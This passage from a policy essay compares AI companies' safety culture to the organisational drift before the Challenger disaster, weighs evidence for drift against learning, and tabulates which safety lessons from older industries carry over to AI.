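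### Are AI companies drifting as NASA did?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies show the same organisational drift that preceded the Challenger disaster. Competition makes safety tests look like delays. Each release without a disaster makes the next seem safer, although the tests may have missed the danger. Safety researchers have left several companies, complaining that products took priority over safety, which suggests that their concerns did not reach or persuade the people in charge. The companies also largely write, run and enforce the tests meant to restrain them.

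But Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence does not prove drift. Departures and rewritten safety policies could mean that the companies are learning and adapting. AI companies also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did before their disasters. AI researchers often cannot tell whether odd behaviour is a warning, whereas engineers could measure a burned O-ring.

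Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell drift from learning. A company that is learning should change its safety policy when it discovers something new about safety, while one that is drifting should loosen its policy when rivals make a move. So far the evidence is mixed. Several frameworks allow a company to adjust its safeguards if rivals have weaker ones, which fits drift, but OpenAI also shelved a model that failed its alignment tests. Timing alone can't show whether a company is drifting or learning. If four rivals each release a model every three months, there is a release about every three weeks, so almost any policy change will come soon after one.

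In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that competition has improved safety, because companies that want to release new models have a strong incentive to build better tools for aligning them. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a model that ignores instructions, but competition gives companies much less reason to look for rare dangers that mainly threaten other people. Safety standards can also drift among people who still care about safety, as they did among the shuttle engineers who accepted damaged O-rings for years while trying to fly safely.

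### The lessons compared

| Lesson from the older industries | Does it carry over? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set one minimum standard for all competitors | Yes | A few companies lead, and each gains if the others are careful |
| Keep safety checks independent of the people under pressure to release | Yes | AI companies face the same pressure |
| Report near misses confidentially | If someone builds the condition | A neutral body that protects those who report |
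| Investigate accidents independently | If someone builds the condition | Access to records, staff and models |
| Require approval before release | If someone builds the condition | Agreed tests, and rules for training and internal use |
| Let the industry inspect itself | If someone builds the condition | Inspectors who keep secrets, and a regulator that can stop work |
| Hire outside auditors | If someone builds the condition | Independent pay and frequent updates |
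| Make companies buy insurance | If someone builds the condition | A legal requirement and an insurer that inspects; it cannot cover the worst case |
| Rely on a voluntary pause | No | The prize is too large and nobody can yet check compliance |
| Recall a product after it does harm | No, once others have the weights | Nobody can retrieve every copy |
| Wait for a disaster before writing the rules | No | The worst accident might leave no chance to learn |
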